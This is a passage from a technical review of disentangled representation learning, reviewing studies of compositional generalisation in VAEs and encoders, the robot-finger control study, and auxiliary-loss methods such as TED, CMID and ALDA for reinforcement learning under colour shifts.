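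The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. To recover a factor, the classifier only has to decode it. In a matrix puzzle, the model must also find out which attributes follow a rule, and comparing attributes across pictures may be easier if each attribute has its own latent. A robot policy could face either kind of problem, depending on its task. However, the reasoning result concerns sample efficiency, and an encoder that speeds up learning on familiar images may still fail on unfamiliar ones.

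### Squares on the wrong side

Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, tested new combinations directly. They removed certain images from the training data, trained VAEs, β-VAEs and FactorVAEs on the rest, and checked whether the models could reconstruct what they had never seen. The exclusions came in three grades of difficulty, shown here for dSprites:

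| Split | Excluded from training | Reconstructed in the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Recombination-to-element | Ellipses near one corner, within one range of sizes and rotations (1 of 243 cells) | Yes |
| Recombination-to-range | All squares in the right half of the image | No |
| Extrapolation | All shapes in the right half of the image | No |

In the second split, the training data included squares on the left and other shapes on the right, but no squares on the right. This excluded about a sixth of the dataset, compared with 0.4% for the single cell. With only one cell missing, a model can succeed by interpolating between very similar images, and Montero and colleagues think this is what happened. The same pattern appeared in 3D Shapes when they withheld one shape in half of the colours.

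Disentanglement scores varied widely across the models. They were unrelated to success on the excluded images but did affect the kind of mistake the models made. Given an excluded image of a square on the right, entangled models tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while more disentangled ones drew the most similar shape they had seen there.

Montero and colleagues then removed the encoder and gave a decoder the true factor values. This decoder had a better average reconstruction score but still could not draw the missing squares. A more demanding task did not solve the problem either. They asked a model to change one property of an image to match a second image, for example to give a heart the position of an ellipse. The model scored 0.71 for disentanglement in the recombination-to-range split, yet its error (negative log-likelihood) rose from 50 on training images to 346 on the excluded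 ones.

### Predicting factors instead of drawing images

An agent does not need to generate images, so for control it matters more whether the encoder's output remains correct. Schott and colleagues measured this in a benchmark of 17 approaches and more than 2,000 models. The approaches included β-VAE, Ada-GVAE and SlowVAE, ordinary networks trained with labels, and networks pre-trained on large photo collections. For the disentangling methods, they froze the encoder and trained an MLP to predict the factors from its output.

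The datasets were dSprites, 3D Shapes, a set of altered celebrity faces, and MPI3D, which contains photographs of objects on a robotic finger. About 30% of the images in each dataset were used for training and 70% for testing. One split withheld combinations of familiar values from training, another withheld intermediate values, and a third withheld the values at one end of the range.

No approach solved all the splits. Performance dropped most on MPI3D, whereas on 3D Shapes many models handled new combinations and intermediate values well. When a factor lay outside its training range, the models predicted values too close to the training average. For instance, a model trained on sizes 1 to 3, with an average of 2, might predict size 3 for an object of size 5. If just one factor was out of range, however, predictions of the others stayed fairly accurate. This is encouraging for a policy that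 needs an object's position and can ignore its unfamiliar colour.

Schott and colleagues found a correlation of 0.63 between DCI disentanglement and accuracy on the withheld images, which seems to contradict the results of Montero and colleagues. But the correlation varied between datasets and splits, and the disentangling methods as a group did worse than networks trained directly on labels. The two studies also used different measures, with Schott and colleagues scoring predicted factors and Montero and colleagues scoring reconstructed images. As in DARLA, the correlation may partly reflect how informative the encoders are.

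In a further test, Schott and colleagues replaced the encoder with an artificial one that output the true factors of the test images, apart from reordering and sign changes. The MLP then predicted the withheld cases almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.99, where 1 is perfect), so the readout worked once its input was right. But its task was easy because it only had to copy each factor to the correct output. Policies often have to combine factors, and the linear readouts analysed by Lippl and Stachenfeld could fail at this even with a perfect representation.

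Results for classification are similar. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) tested whether an MLP trained on β-VAE representations could identify both the shape and the size of objects in new combinations of the two. Its accuracy, corrected for chance, was 0% on dSprites, 15% on 3D Shapes and 2% on MPI3D. All the models tested did well when the test images were a random sample, so the new combinations caused the drop.

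### Whether the encoder or the decoder fails

The decoder failed even with perfect inputs, which suggested that decoders might have caused the missing squares. An earlier study by Watters and colleagues supported this view. They trained a model on images in which circles never appeared in the middle, and its encoder still placed circles from that region correctly in its latent space.

Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in Latent Space*, reached a different conclusion by examining the latents of highly disentangled models. For squares on the right of a dSprites image, the encoder's output shifted towards values it had produced for familiar combinations. The team reproduced the success with circles, but it disappeared when they added a second shape and withheld only squares from the middle. Encoders trained directly on the true factor values, without a decoder, made the same kind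 of mistake, as did encoders retrained on incomplete data with a frozen decoder trained on the full dataset.

Encoders and decoders can thus fail independently. Encoder failures are more serious for agents because the policy acts on the encoder's output.

The best predictor of success was whether the two factors affected the same part of the image. When Montero and colleagues withheld certain pairings of floor and wall colour in 3D Shapes, the models generalised. Floor and wall occupy different pixels, so an encoder can read each colour from its own region. The models failed when the withheld pairings involved a square's shape and position, which jointly determine the same pixels. Using discrete latents for shape, as in CascadeVAE, made no difference. In DARLA's game, wall colour and object type also mostly affected different pixels, but DARLA's encoder had already trained on every pairing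 of the two.

Some researchers suspect that the models fail because they don't divide the image into objects and background, and so have no separate parts to move or recolour. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) follows this up with models that do.

*Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) traced the decoder's failure in a much simpler setting. A network received the exact coordinates of a point and was trained to draw a blurred spot there. The training data covered every horizontal and every vertical coordinate but left out a square region in the middle. Given coordinates in that region, the network drew several spots by superimposing memorised training images that shared one of the two coordinates. Although its input was perfectly disentangled, its later layers mixed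 the coordinates again.

Two remedies worked. One gave each coordinate its own two-dimensional map inside the network and penalised complicated maps. The other added training images of plain vertical and horizontal stripes, which show one coordinate at a time. Trained on stripes alone, the network drew a cross at the requested place, and a few spot images taught it to keep only the intersection. With spots alone, the number of training images needed grew roughly with the cube of the image's width, so doubling the width required about eight times as many, compared with twice as many when stripes were included.

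### When recombination is provable

Mathematical work since 2023 has identified conditions under which a model must handle new combinations correctly. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, consider decoders of the form

f(z) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + … + f_K(z_K)

Each block z_k holds the latents of one object, and f_k draws that object's contribution to the image. Suppose the training images show two balls that are both low, or one high and one low, but never both high. If the images are sums, then at every pixel

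(high, high) = (high, low) + (low, high) − (low, low)

This is the same arithmetic that gave the value of an unseen cube from three familiar ones, applied to pixels instead of rewards.

Lachapelle and colleagues proved that a model trained only to reconstruct images will separate the blocks, and will also draw every recombination of familiar blocks correctly, provided that:

- the true image-generating process and the learned decoder are both additive, with the same division into blocks;
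- reconstruction of the training images is perfect, and each image corresponds to exactly one set of factor values;
- each object's contribution changes with its factors in a sufficiently nonlinear way and is different for different factor values;
- the factors vary continuously, and the training data form a connected region, so that one can pass gradually from any training example to any other.

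The nonlinearity condition rules out the rotation problem. With a purely linear decoder, any invertible mixture of the factors is still a sum of separate terms, so additivity does not exclude it. Under these conditions, the theorem holds even when the factors are correlated. But it does not separate the attributes inside a block, and it does not cover scenes in which one object partly hides another or two objects look identical.

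Experiments with two moving balls agreed with the theory. On images with both balls in the upper half, which training had left out, the additive model scored 89.5 out of 100 for recovering their heights, and an unrestricted decoder scored 73.7. When the balls moved in two dimensions and their positions were correlated, the additive model scored 99.9 on familiar images and the unrestricted one scored 78.1. Lachapelle and colleagues stress that disentanglement on the training images is not enough by itself to handle new combinations, because two decoders can give the same results on all of those images and different results on others.

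*Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (2023) treats the problem more generally, modelling an image as separate components combined by a function. Its guarantee requires the model to have the right combining structure and the training data to cover the components well enough. *Interaction Asymmetry* (2024) extends the additive case to decoders that also contain a limited set of products of latents from different blocks, which allows some interaction between objects.

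### Why encoders are harder to constrain

These theorems concern decoders, and *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (2023) adds a condition for the encoder. According to the summary in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025), an additive decoder is enough for compositional generalisation if the encoder is consistent with it. This means that the encoder recovers the latents from images the decoder generates, including images with new combinations of latents.

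In *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?*, Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) explain why engineers cannot build the right structure into an encoder as they can into a decoder. In an additive decoder, changing one slot has the same effect on the pixels whatever the other slots contain. This means the mixed second derivative ∂²f/∂z_k∂z_l is zero for every pair of slots, which engineers can enforce for all latents, including unseen combinations. The corresponding rule for an encoder depends on the directions in which real images can vary around each image. Nobody knows those directions for unseen combinations, so there is no fixed rule to impose.

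Brady and colleagues tested encoders on realistic synthetic images of animals. All of them identified at least 99.8% of familiar combinations completely, but their accuracy on new ones depended on what was being combined:

| New combination | Slot Attention, trained with labels | Transformer, trained with labels | Transformer, trained without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and background | 0.002% | 0.008% | 7.9% |
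| Animal and texture | 53.2% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Two animals | 98.0% | 95.9% | 99.9% |

The two animals never overlapped, and the encoders handled them well, which matches the finding of Montero and colleagues about factors that affect separate pixels. The encoder with Slot Attention failed almost completely on new backgrounds, so slots do not guarantee success.

Pre-training on large image collections improved the results considerably, and more data generally helped more. DINOv2 and SigLIP2, two vision networks trained at very large scale, did better on new backgrounds than networks pre-trained on the smaller ImageNet collection. Broad pre-training can therefore substitute for built-in structure, but it requires more data.

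Brady and colleagues also improved results without extra data by using a decoder that limits interaction between slots. In "replay", they shuffle slots from different training images, let the decoder draw the resulting scenes, and train the encoder to recover the slots. In "search", they start from the encoder's guess for a new image and adjust the slots step by step until the decoder reproduces the image. Replay greatly improved accuracy on new backgrounds, and search improved it further. Search also helped with new textures, where replay was not possible because texture and animal share a slot. An agent could use replay before policy training with no extra computation later, but search would add an optimisation to every frame the agent acts on.

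*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) and *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) both describe the relationship between disentanglement and compositional generalisation as unsettled. However, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) cites a study of CLIP, a family of networks trained on images and captions, in which models with more disentangled representations were more accurate on unusual pairings of attributes and objects. It also argues that a model which handles all combinations perfectly must represent an image as a sum of separate parts, one for each concept. This requirement is weaker than giving every factor its own latent, because it still holds after the representation is rotated.

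## The robot-finger study: 240 encoders and 11,520 policies

Träuble and colleagues released the largest direct test of disentanglement in control in 2021 and published it in 2022. They trained 11,520 policies for a robot finger on the outputs of 240 encoders, some almost perfectly disentangled. More disentangled encoders led to slightly higher rewards on unfamiliar colours, but the advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for how accurately a small network could recover the factors from each encoder's output.

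### One finger, one cube and seven factors

The robot is a single finger with three joints, above a bowl-shaped arena containing one cube. It exists both as hardware and as a simulation. The images and the encoder design came from *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* (Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues, 2020). The scenes have seven factors: the three joint angles, the cube's position along two axes, its rotation and its colour. The dataset has one million simulated images, which cover about 0.065% of the 1.52 billion possible scenes, and 1,809 labelled photographs of the real robot. The factors are partly correlated because the finger cannot pass through the cube or the floor. The finger also often hides part of the cube.

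The small networks common in disentanglement research failed on these images. The cube's rotation and the lowest joint were hardest to capture because they change few pixels. DARLA's first encoder failed to capture the hats and cans for the same reason. Dittadi and colleagues switched to a much deeper encoder with 23 convolutional layers and trained 1,080 VAEs. Half learned from unlabelled images, and half used Ada-GVAE on pairs of images that differed in exactly one factor. Only Ada-GVAE produced fully disentangled encoders, and 29% of its models scored above 0.99 on DCI disentanglement.

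They then trained small predictors to recover the factors for some cube colours and tested them on other colours from the encoder's training data. Predictors based on decision trees made clearly smaller errors when the representation was more disentangled. For MLPs the correlation was mild, and the benefit appeared mainly when disentanglement was nearly perfect. This difference is expected, because MLPs can undo a mixture of factors far more easily than trees. When the test colours were also absent from the encoder's training data, or the images came from the real robot, disentanglement made little difference to either kind of predictor.

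### From encoders to policies

Träuble and colleagues used 120 β-VAEs and 120 Ada-GVAEs, each with ten latents, for the control experiments. Within each group they varied β (1, 2 or 4), whether β took effect at once or gradually, and whether the training images contained added noise, and they used ten random seeds per setting. They froze the encoders before training the policies.

Each policy was an MLP with two hidden layers of 256 units. It received the ten latents, the exact angles and velocities of the joints and, in the pushing task, the target position, so only the cube's position and rotation had to come from the camera image. The policies learned with soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning algorithm that reuses stored experience and encourages varied actions as well as high reward.

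In the reaching task, the finger had two seconds to touch a fixed cube, and the reward at each step was proportional to how much closer the fingertip had come. Success is the fraction of the initial distance that the finger covers, where 1 means it touches the centre of a face of the cube. In the pushing task, the finger had four seconds to move the cube to a target, and success is the overlap between the cube and the target volume. At about 80% overlap, the task looks solved.

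The researchers trained 20 reaching policies for each of the 240 encoders, 4,800 in total. Pushing takes about ten times as much computation, so they used 96 encoders with ten policies each, which added 960. They then trained all 5,760 again with an additional penalty, described below, bringing the total to 11,520. All reaching policies became almost perfect on their training colours, and almost all pushing policies learned the task satisfactorily.

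There were seven test environments:

| Object | Colours | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated cube | The four colours from policy training | Nothing |
| Simulated cube | Four colours that only the encoder had trained on | Colour, for the policy (OOD1) |
| Simulated cube | Four colours that neither had trained on | Colour, for both (OOD2) |
| Simulated sphere (three environments) | Each of the three colour sets above | Shape, for both (OOD2) |
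| Object on the real robot | Several | Camera images, for both (OOD2) |

Colour doesn't matter for the task, so a policy that ignored it would do equally well on the first two rows. A separate latent for colour should help most here.

### The correlation that disappeared

Rewards on the OOD1 colours were slightly higher for encoders with better disentanglement scores, but these encoders also tended to be more informative. Dittadi explains in his thesis that when an Ada-GVAE was not fully disentangled, this was usually because strong regularisation had caused it not to encode the cube's rotation. Such an encoder scores lower for disentanglement and also leaves out information the policy might need.

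To separate the two explanations, Träuble and colleagues proceeded in four steps:

1. For each encoder, they trained MLPs on 10,000 labelled examples to predict the true factors. The accuracy of these MLPs served as the measure of informativeness.
2. They predicted each reward from informativeness alone, by averaging over the five nearest cases in MLP accuracy.
3. They subtracted the predicted reward from the actual one. The remainder, or residual, is the part of the reward that informativeness does not explain.
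4. They correlated the residuals with the disentanglement scores.

An invented example with six encoders shows how this works. For simplicity, the predicted reward is the average reward of the three encoders with the same accuracy.

| Encoder | Accuracy | Disentanglement | Reward | Predicted reward | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.2 | 50 | 51 | −1 |
| B | 80% | 0.3 | 53 | 51 | +2 |
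| C | 80% | 0.4 | 50 | 51 | −1 |
| D | 95% | 0.6 | 80 | 81 | −1 |
| E | 95% | 0.7 | 83 | 81 | +2 |
| F | 95% | 0.8 | 80 | 81 | −1 |

Disentanglement and reward have a rank correlation (which compares only the order of the values) of 0.79. But among encoders of equal accuracy, the more disentangled ones do no better, and the correlation between disentanglement and the residuals is exactly 0. If the rewards had instead been 49, 51 and 53 in the first group and 79, 81 and 83 in the second, the residuals would have risen with disentanglement in both groups, and the correlation between them would have been 0.48.

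The real data behaved much like the table. These are the approximate rank correlations with OOD1 reward for fully trained reaching policies:

| Disentanglement score | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| DCI | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| MIG | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| SAP | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Modularity | −0.30 | −0.28 |

SAP resembles MIG but compares how well the two best latents predict a factor, and modularity measures whether each latent depends on a single factor. If each of the 240 encoders counts as one observation, correlations below about 0.13 are not statistically significant. The correlation with modularity remained after the adjustment, but its sign was the opposite of what we would expect if separation helped. Dittadi and colleagues had also found that neither SAP nor modularity captured disentanglement properly on these images. On the OOD2 colours, DCI, MIG and SAP had almost no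 correlation with reward even before the adjustment. Pushing gave similar results.

After 20,000 of the 400,000 training steps, policies for the reaching task tended to perform better on the training colours when their encoders were more disentangled. The correlation was about 0.4 for both DCI and MIG, but adjusting for informativeness turned both correlations slightly negative. This weakens the case that disentanglement itself lets a policy learn faster.

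However, the adjustment may remove too much. An MLP trained on 10,000 examples scores well if the information is both present and easy to extract. If separating the factors helps the policy by making them easier to extract, the adjustment subtracts a real benefit of disentanglement. The result therefore shows only that separation brought no advantage beyond making the factors easier for an MLP to read. The comparison between equally informative encoders is also partly a comparison between training methods, since almost all the β-VAEs had lower DCI and MIG scores than any Ada-GVAE.

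### Pushing the policy to use separate factors

An ordinary MLP has no built-in preference for using separate factors, so Träuble and colleagues tried to encourage one by repeating all the policy training with L1 regularisation, which adds the absolute values of the first-layer weights to the loss. Suppose a unit in that layer should depend only on the cube's position. If position has its own latent, the weights can be 1 and 0, for a penalty of 1. If position and colour have been rotated by 45 degrees, the unit requires two weights with absolute values of about 0.71, for a penalty of 1.41. A penalty on squared weights would be 1 in both cases, so it would not favour the separate factors.

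The policies became more robust, especially on the OOD1 colours, though training reward fell negligibly for reaching and considerably for pushing. But the gain in robustness had no clear link to disentanglement. With the penalty, the correlations between OOD1 reward and DCI, MIG and SAP were between 0.13 and 0.17, and all three became negative after the adjustment. On the training colours, the adjusted correlations for fully trained reaching policies were about 0.2 without the penalty and about −0.2 with it, which is hard to reconcile with a general benefit from disentanglement.

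Lachapelle and colleagues' sparse predictors benefited from disentangled features mainly when few factors mattered and examples were scarce. In the robot-finger study, the policy needed up to three of seven factors and trained for about 2,400 episodes, so it had fewer irrelevant factors to ignore and more opportunity to learn which ones they were. This could explain why the two studies' results differ, though the robot-finger study did not vary the number of relevant factors or the amount of training.

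### What did predict transfer

Performance on familiar colours and reconstruction quality both helped predict performance on the OOD1 colours, but not on OOD2. Träuble and colleagues found that what they call generalisation scores predicted OOD2 performance much better. To compute a score, they train a small MLP for each factor on the policy's four training colours, test the MLPs under the shift of interest, and average their errors over all factors except the one that has changed. For the new colours in simulation, this score had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the reaching policies' rewards, and about 0.6 after adjustment for ordinary informativeness. Most of the relationship came from how accurately the MLPs predicted the cube's position and rotation, the two things the policy could learn only from the image.

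The score is useful because training a reaching policy takes about 1,000 times as much computation as this kind of factor prediction. Dittadi recommends testing factor predictors on a few labelled images from the real robot, keeping the best encoders, and training policies only for those. The shifts need not match exactly, because success with new colours in simulation also correlated with success on the real robot. He suspects that the method works best when the predictor resembles the policy network and both depend on the same factors. Träuble and colleagues found no correlation between rewards under distribution shift and the accuracy of tree-based predictors on familiar images.

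Dittadi and colleagues also trained encoders on images with fine random noise in every pixel and a coarse pattern of light and dark patches to imitate uneven lighting. This noise also made factor prediction significantly better under OOD2 but had no effect under OOD1, as one would expect of a change that makes only the encoder more robust. With noise, the average error in the cube's position on real photographs was below 5% of the range on each axis, or about 1.1 centimetres. Without it, even a perfectly disentangled encoder, which gave colour its own latent on familiar images, often encoded the rotation wrongly when the cube had an unfamiliar colour.

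The policies transferred well, whatever the cause. Träuble and colleagues tested 960 reaching policies on a sphere, although every encoder had been trained only on cubes. With the policy's training colours, all of the policies came within 5 centimetres of the sphere on average, and the mean success score was 95%. More than 98.5% came that close with the OOD1 colours, and almost 70% did with colours that were also new to the encoder. Reaching is a lenient test of transfer to a new shape, since it only requires the object's position.

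The researchers ran 960 reaching policies on the real robot with a red cube in two positions, without fine-tuning or prior randomisation of the simulation's appearance. Many got close to the cube, and those with noise-trained encoders did better. The researchers then chose 50 policies whose encoders had high generalisation scores on real images and tested them with green and blue cubes in four positions. About 80% brought the finger within 5 centimetres of the cube. Because these policies were selected, this figure reflects how well the selection method works, and the average policy would probably do worse. The researchers also demonstrated individual successes at pushing on the real robot but did not measure a success rate.

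### Why DARLA pointed the other way

These results seem to conflict with the correlation of 0.6 between disentanglement and reward that Higgins and colleagues found in DARLA's rooms. Much of the conflict arises because the two teams measured different things. DARLA's disentanglement score was a classifier's accuracy on new pairings of room and object. It is similar to the finger study's generalisation scores, which also correlated with reward, and unlike DCI and MIG, it does not depend on whether each factor has its own latent.

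Higgins and colleagues also did not adjust for how well a predictor could recover the room and the object from each encoder. Although DARLA's encoder preserved less of the image overall, it may have represented the object type more accurately than the other encoders did. The DARLA correlation should therefore be compared with the unadjusted figures of 0.12 to 0.24 in the finger study. It is still much higher, so the missing adjustment cannot fully explain the difference between the studies.

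The range of β is a less convincing reason. The finger study used only 1, 2 and 4, while DARLA used 175 for its robot arm, although these values are not directly comparable because the images and networks differed. A narrow range would be a problem if it had left all the encoders about equally disentangled, but the Ada-GVAEs ensured a wide spread of scores. The narrow range may still have limited how much detail the encoders discarded. If DARLA benefited mainly from losing irrelevant detail, the finger study would have been less likely to find the same effect.

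The tasks and policies also differed. DARLA's agent had to tell cans from hats using the latents alone, while the finger's policy received the joint angles directly and needed only the cube's pose. The correlation of 0.6 also comes from episodic control, which uses every latent to look up similar situations, so irrelevant latents can lead the agent to the wrong memories. An MLP can learn to give them little weight. Scoring DARLA's encoders with DCI and repeating the adjustment would help decide between these explanations.

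### How far the result reaches

The negative result comes from a narrow set of conditions. All 240 encoders were autoencoders with ten latents, so the policy never had to find a few relevant entries among hundreds. Träuble and colleagues expect other kinds of encoder to show similar trends but did not test any. Each scene contained only one movable object, so the study doesn't show whether disentanglement helps when an agent has to distinguish or compare several objects. The controlled shifts changed the object's colour and shape, but none tested combinations of familiar values that had been held out of training, such as red cubes on the left.

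All the policies were MLPs trained with SAC. An earlier study on the same robot had found that two other algorithms performed much like SAC on pushing, so the algorithm probably matters less than the network. A policy that reads its input one factor at a time might benefit from disentanglement even though the MLPs did not, as decision trees did when Dittadi and colleagues used them to predict factors. Because the encoders were frozen, reward could not influence which factors they separated or how precisely they represented the cube.

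## TED, CMID and ALDA: disentangling features while the policy learns

DARLA and the robot-finger study trained their encoders and froze them before training any policy. Three later methods, TED (2022), CMID (2023) and ALDA (2024), train the encoder on the images the agent collects as it learns. Each adds an auxiliary loss, a training objective alongside reward. All three improved the agent's return (its total reward per episode) after changes in colour, but none of the experiments fully establishes that disentanglement caused the improvement.

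Training the encoder and policy together makes the tests harder, because the encoder is trained only on the policy's images, so a colour that is new to the policy is also new to the encoder. In the finger study, disentanglement scores had almost no correlation with reward when the test images fell outside the encoder's training distribution.

### Telling consecutive frames from shuffled ones

*Temporal Disentanglement of Representations for Improved Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Dunion, McInroe and colleagues, 2022) presents TED, a method that gets labels from the order of an agent's observations, without manual annotation. A classifier receives the representations of two observations and predicts whether the second came directly after the first. Half of the non-consecutive pairs combine observations from different episodes, which often differ in properties that stay fixed within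 an episode, such as colour. The other half combine observations from different moments of one episode, which differ in properties that change, such as position.

If z and z′ are the two representations, the classifier's score is

y = Σᵢ [ |aᵢzᵢ + bᵢz′ᵢ + cᵢ| − (dᵢzᵢ + eᵢ)² ] + f

where training sets the values a to f, and a high score means "consecutive". Each term uses only one feature, meaning one entry of the representation. The classifier's errors also adjust the encoder, so the encoder has to supply features that are useful one at a time.

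A small example shows why this favours separate factors. A cube starts at position 0 with colour 0. In the two real pairs, the cube moves to position 1 or −1 and keeps its colour. In the two false pairs, the position stays at 0 and the colour becomes 1 or −1. If position has its own feature z, then |z′ − z| is 1 for both real pairs and 0 for both false ones, which is enough to tell them apart.

Now suppose the encoder outputs colour + position and colour − position. The second observations become (1, −1) and (−1, 1) in the real pairs, and (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in the false pairs. In both sets, each feature is 1 once and −1 once. Any score that adds one term per feature therefore has the same total over the real pairs as over the false ones, so it cannot be higher for both real pairs than for both false ones. Sums of separate terms failed in the odd-one-out task for the same reason.

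This pressure does not guarantee disentanglement. The representation has 50 or 100 features, and the classifier can succeed using a few disentangled ones while the rest stay entangled. The argument also assumes that the factors are independent. Dunion and colleagues note that proofs exist for factors whose statistics stay constant over time and for factors whose statistics drift, but not for the mix of both that an agent encounters.

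### Recovery after a colour change

The main experiments used simulated control tasks, including swinging up a pole on a cart, spinning an object with a finger, walking, and reaching with a robot arm. Agents trained with colours from a narrow range, then continued training with unseen colours. Dunion and colleagues added TED to RAD and SVEA, two algorithms based on soft actor-critic. RAD trains on randomly cropped images, while SVEA trains its critic, the network that estimates the value of each action, on both original and altered images.

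With TED, both algorithms recovered faster than without it, and in many tasks they handled the new colours immediately. Some competing agents that had performed equally well in training never recovered. TED also helped PPO, another common algorithm, on unseen levels of two platform games. New levels change the layout as well as the colours, so this test also varied features that matter for the task.

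TED raised the disentanglement score of every algorithm it was added to, for example from 0.88 to 0.99 for RAD on the cart and pole. But the scores do not consistently predict recovery. On the same task with SVEA, the agent with TED recovered faster than the agent with CURL, which trains an encoder to give similar outputs for two altered versions of an image, even though TED scored 0.64 and CURL scored 0.92.

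Dunion and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of separation in an ablation that replaced the TED classifier with a standard linear one. On the cart and pole, the linear version improved on plain RAD but did not generalise as well as TED. However, a linear classifier that takes two representations side by side is a poor control, because it cannot detect whether they match. Shuffling changes which observations are paired but hardly changes the observations themselves, so the average linear score is about the same for real and false pairs. A fairer control would be a small network that can compare the two observations but is free to mix their features.

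Haket (2025) tested TED independently in a Delft master's thesis, *Disentangling Latent Representations in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, with mixed results. TED again helped with new colours. On the finger task, RAD's value estimates for the same situation in old and new colours differed by 11.4 on average, and TED cut this to 0.3. In the platform game CoinRun, however, plain PPO learned fastest and lost little on new levels, while TED did worse throughout. This was not an exact replication, because Haket used easy levels and the original study used hard ones. Haket also could not reproduce the disentanglement scores from the published description.

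The same thesis contains a rare test of a change to the task itself, using a racing game in which the track's friction varied during each episode. Plain PPO clearly beat both TED and GED, Haket's extension of TED that replaces its fixed formula with a small neural network for each feature. Haket warns against reading much into a single environment, but it is not obvious how separating the visible factors would help when the change is in how the car responds.

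*Disentangled World Models* reports higher returns than TED on control tasks whose colours changed midway through training. The comparison favours the newer agent because it had been pre-trained on a million video frames. The paper's ablation is more informative. When the researchers removed the β-VAE penalty from both pre-training and fine-tuning, the agent learned more slowly on the one pair of tasks they tested. But the penalty also discards detail, as it does in DARLA.

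### When colour and size always go together

In *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Dunion, McInroe and colleagues proposed CMID for training data with correlated factors.

Suppose the training set has equal numbers of large and small cubes, with every large cube blue and every small one green, and the test swaps the colours. The agent needs to know the size. The table compares an encoder that stores size and colour separately with one that merges them into a single feature.

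| Cube | Size feature | Colour feature | Merged feature (size + colour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large blue (training) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Small green (training) | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Large green (test) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Small blue (test) | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Minimising the mutual information between features (how much one reveals about another) fails here for the same reason as the total-correlation penalty. The size feature completely reveals the colour feature, so the correct encoder receives a penalty of 1 bit. An encoder can avoid this penalty by using the merged feature and keeping the other constant. This loses no information in training, but in the test the merged feature is 0 for every cube, so the agent cannot tell large cubes from small ones.

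CMID minimises conditional mutual information instead. It measures how much the other features reveal about a feature when that feature's previous value and the previous action are already known:

I(zₜⁿ ; zₜ⁻ⁿ | zₜ₋₁ⁿ, aₜ₋₁), averaged over all features n

Here zₜⁿ is feature n at time t, zₜ⁻ⁿ is all the other features, and aₜ₋₁ is the previous action. A cube does not change size between frames, so once its previous size is known, its colour gives no further information about its current size. The penalty on the correct encoder therefore falls from 1 bit to 0.

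The merged feature also has a penalty of 0, because its previous value determines its current one. The same is true of any mixture of properties that stay fixed during an episode. Conditioning therefore stops penalising the correct encoder but does not force the agent to find it. If large cubes were always blue in training, no reward could teach the agent whether size or colour mattered, so the experiments included some exceptions to the pairing.

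To estimate the conditional mutual information between features, CMID keeps one feature from a time step and takes all the others from a different step, where the kept feature's previous value and the agent's previous action were similar. A second network learns to distinguish the original combinations from the swapped ones, while the encoder learns to prevent this network from telling them apart. In theory, the method should condition on the whole episode so far, but Dunion and colleagues used only the previous step because longer histories slowed learning.

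### Reversing the pairing

In the experiments, each task had two versions of the body the agent controls. For instance, one cart was narrow with a long pole and the other was wide with a short pole, so each needed different control. The first body was blue in 95% of its training episodes and green in the rest, while the second was green in 95% and blue in the rest. The table shows average returns immediately after the reversal, out of a maximum of 1,000. DrQ, like SVEA, relies on altered copies of the training images.

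| Method | Cart and pole | Walker | Finger | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEA with CMID | 746 | 794 | 940 | 826 |
| SVEA with TED | 577 | 543 | 755 | 624 |
| SVEA | 233 | 461 | 634 | 686 |
| DrQ | 201 | 417 | 843 | 532 |
| CURL | 262 | 286 | 386 | 306 |

CMID had the highest average on every task, although on the hopper its lead over SVEA was smaller than SVEA's standard error of 171. TED beat plain SVEA on three of the four tasks despite assuming independence. Part of CMID's lead existed before the correlation was reversed, since CMID also improved SVEA's returns in training. When the training correlation was strong, plain SVEA learned the rare pairings poorly, and these became the common ones in the test.

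The test involved no new bodies or colours, and each body had appeared in its unusual colour in 5% of its episodes. It therefore measures whether an agent can learn from rare examples more than whether it can handle combinations it has never met. As the correlation rose from 0.7 to 0.9, SVEA's performance fell while CMID's held up. At 0.99, CMID's performance fell too but stayed above SVEA's. CMID also did better with completely unfamiliar colours, averaging 692 on the cart and pole across 216 of them, compared with 220 for SVEA.

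CMID has the most convincing ablation of the three methods. When Dunion and colleagues removed the conditioning but still minimised mutual information, the agent did worse both in training and after the reversal. An arbitrary auxiliary loss would therefore not have produced the same gain. However, they ran this ablation only on the cart and pole. They also could not measure whether the features were disentangled, because existing scores assume independent factors. Their evidence for disentanglement is a set of images showing which pixels influence each feature. Some of CMID's features responded mainly to the length of the pole, while SVEA's mixed many parts of the scene. CMID also increased training time by 67%.

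### Mapping the unfamiliar back to the familiar

TED and CMID leave it to the policy to cope with an unfamiliar feature value. Batra and Sukhatme (2025), in *Zero shot Generalization of Vision-Based RL Without Data Augmentation*, replace that value with a familiar one. Their method, ALDA, trains an autoencoder with 12 latents, each of which has its own list of 12 learned values. If the encoder outputs z for a latent with listed values v₁ to v₁₂, the method passes on

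Σₖ wₖvₖ, where wₖ is proportional to exp(−β|z − vₖ|)

This β is unrelated to the one in the β-VAE. At its standard setting of 100, nearly all the weight goes to the listed value closest to z. Batra and Sukhatme interpret this as an associative memory, a system that retrieves the stored pattern most similar to its input.

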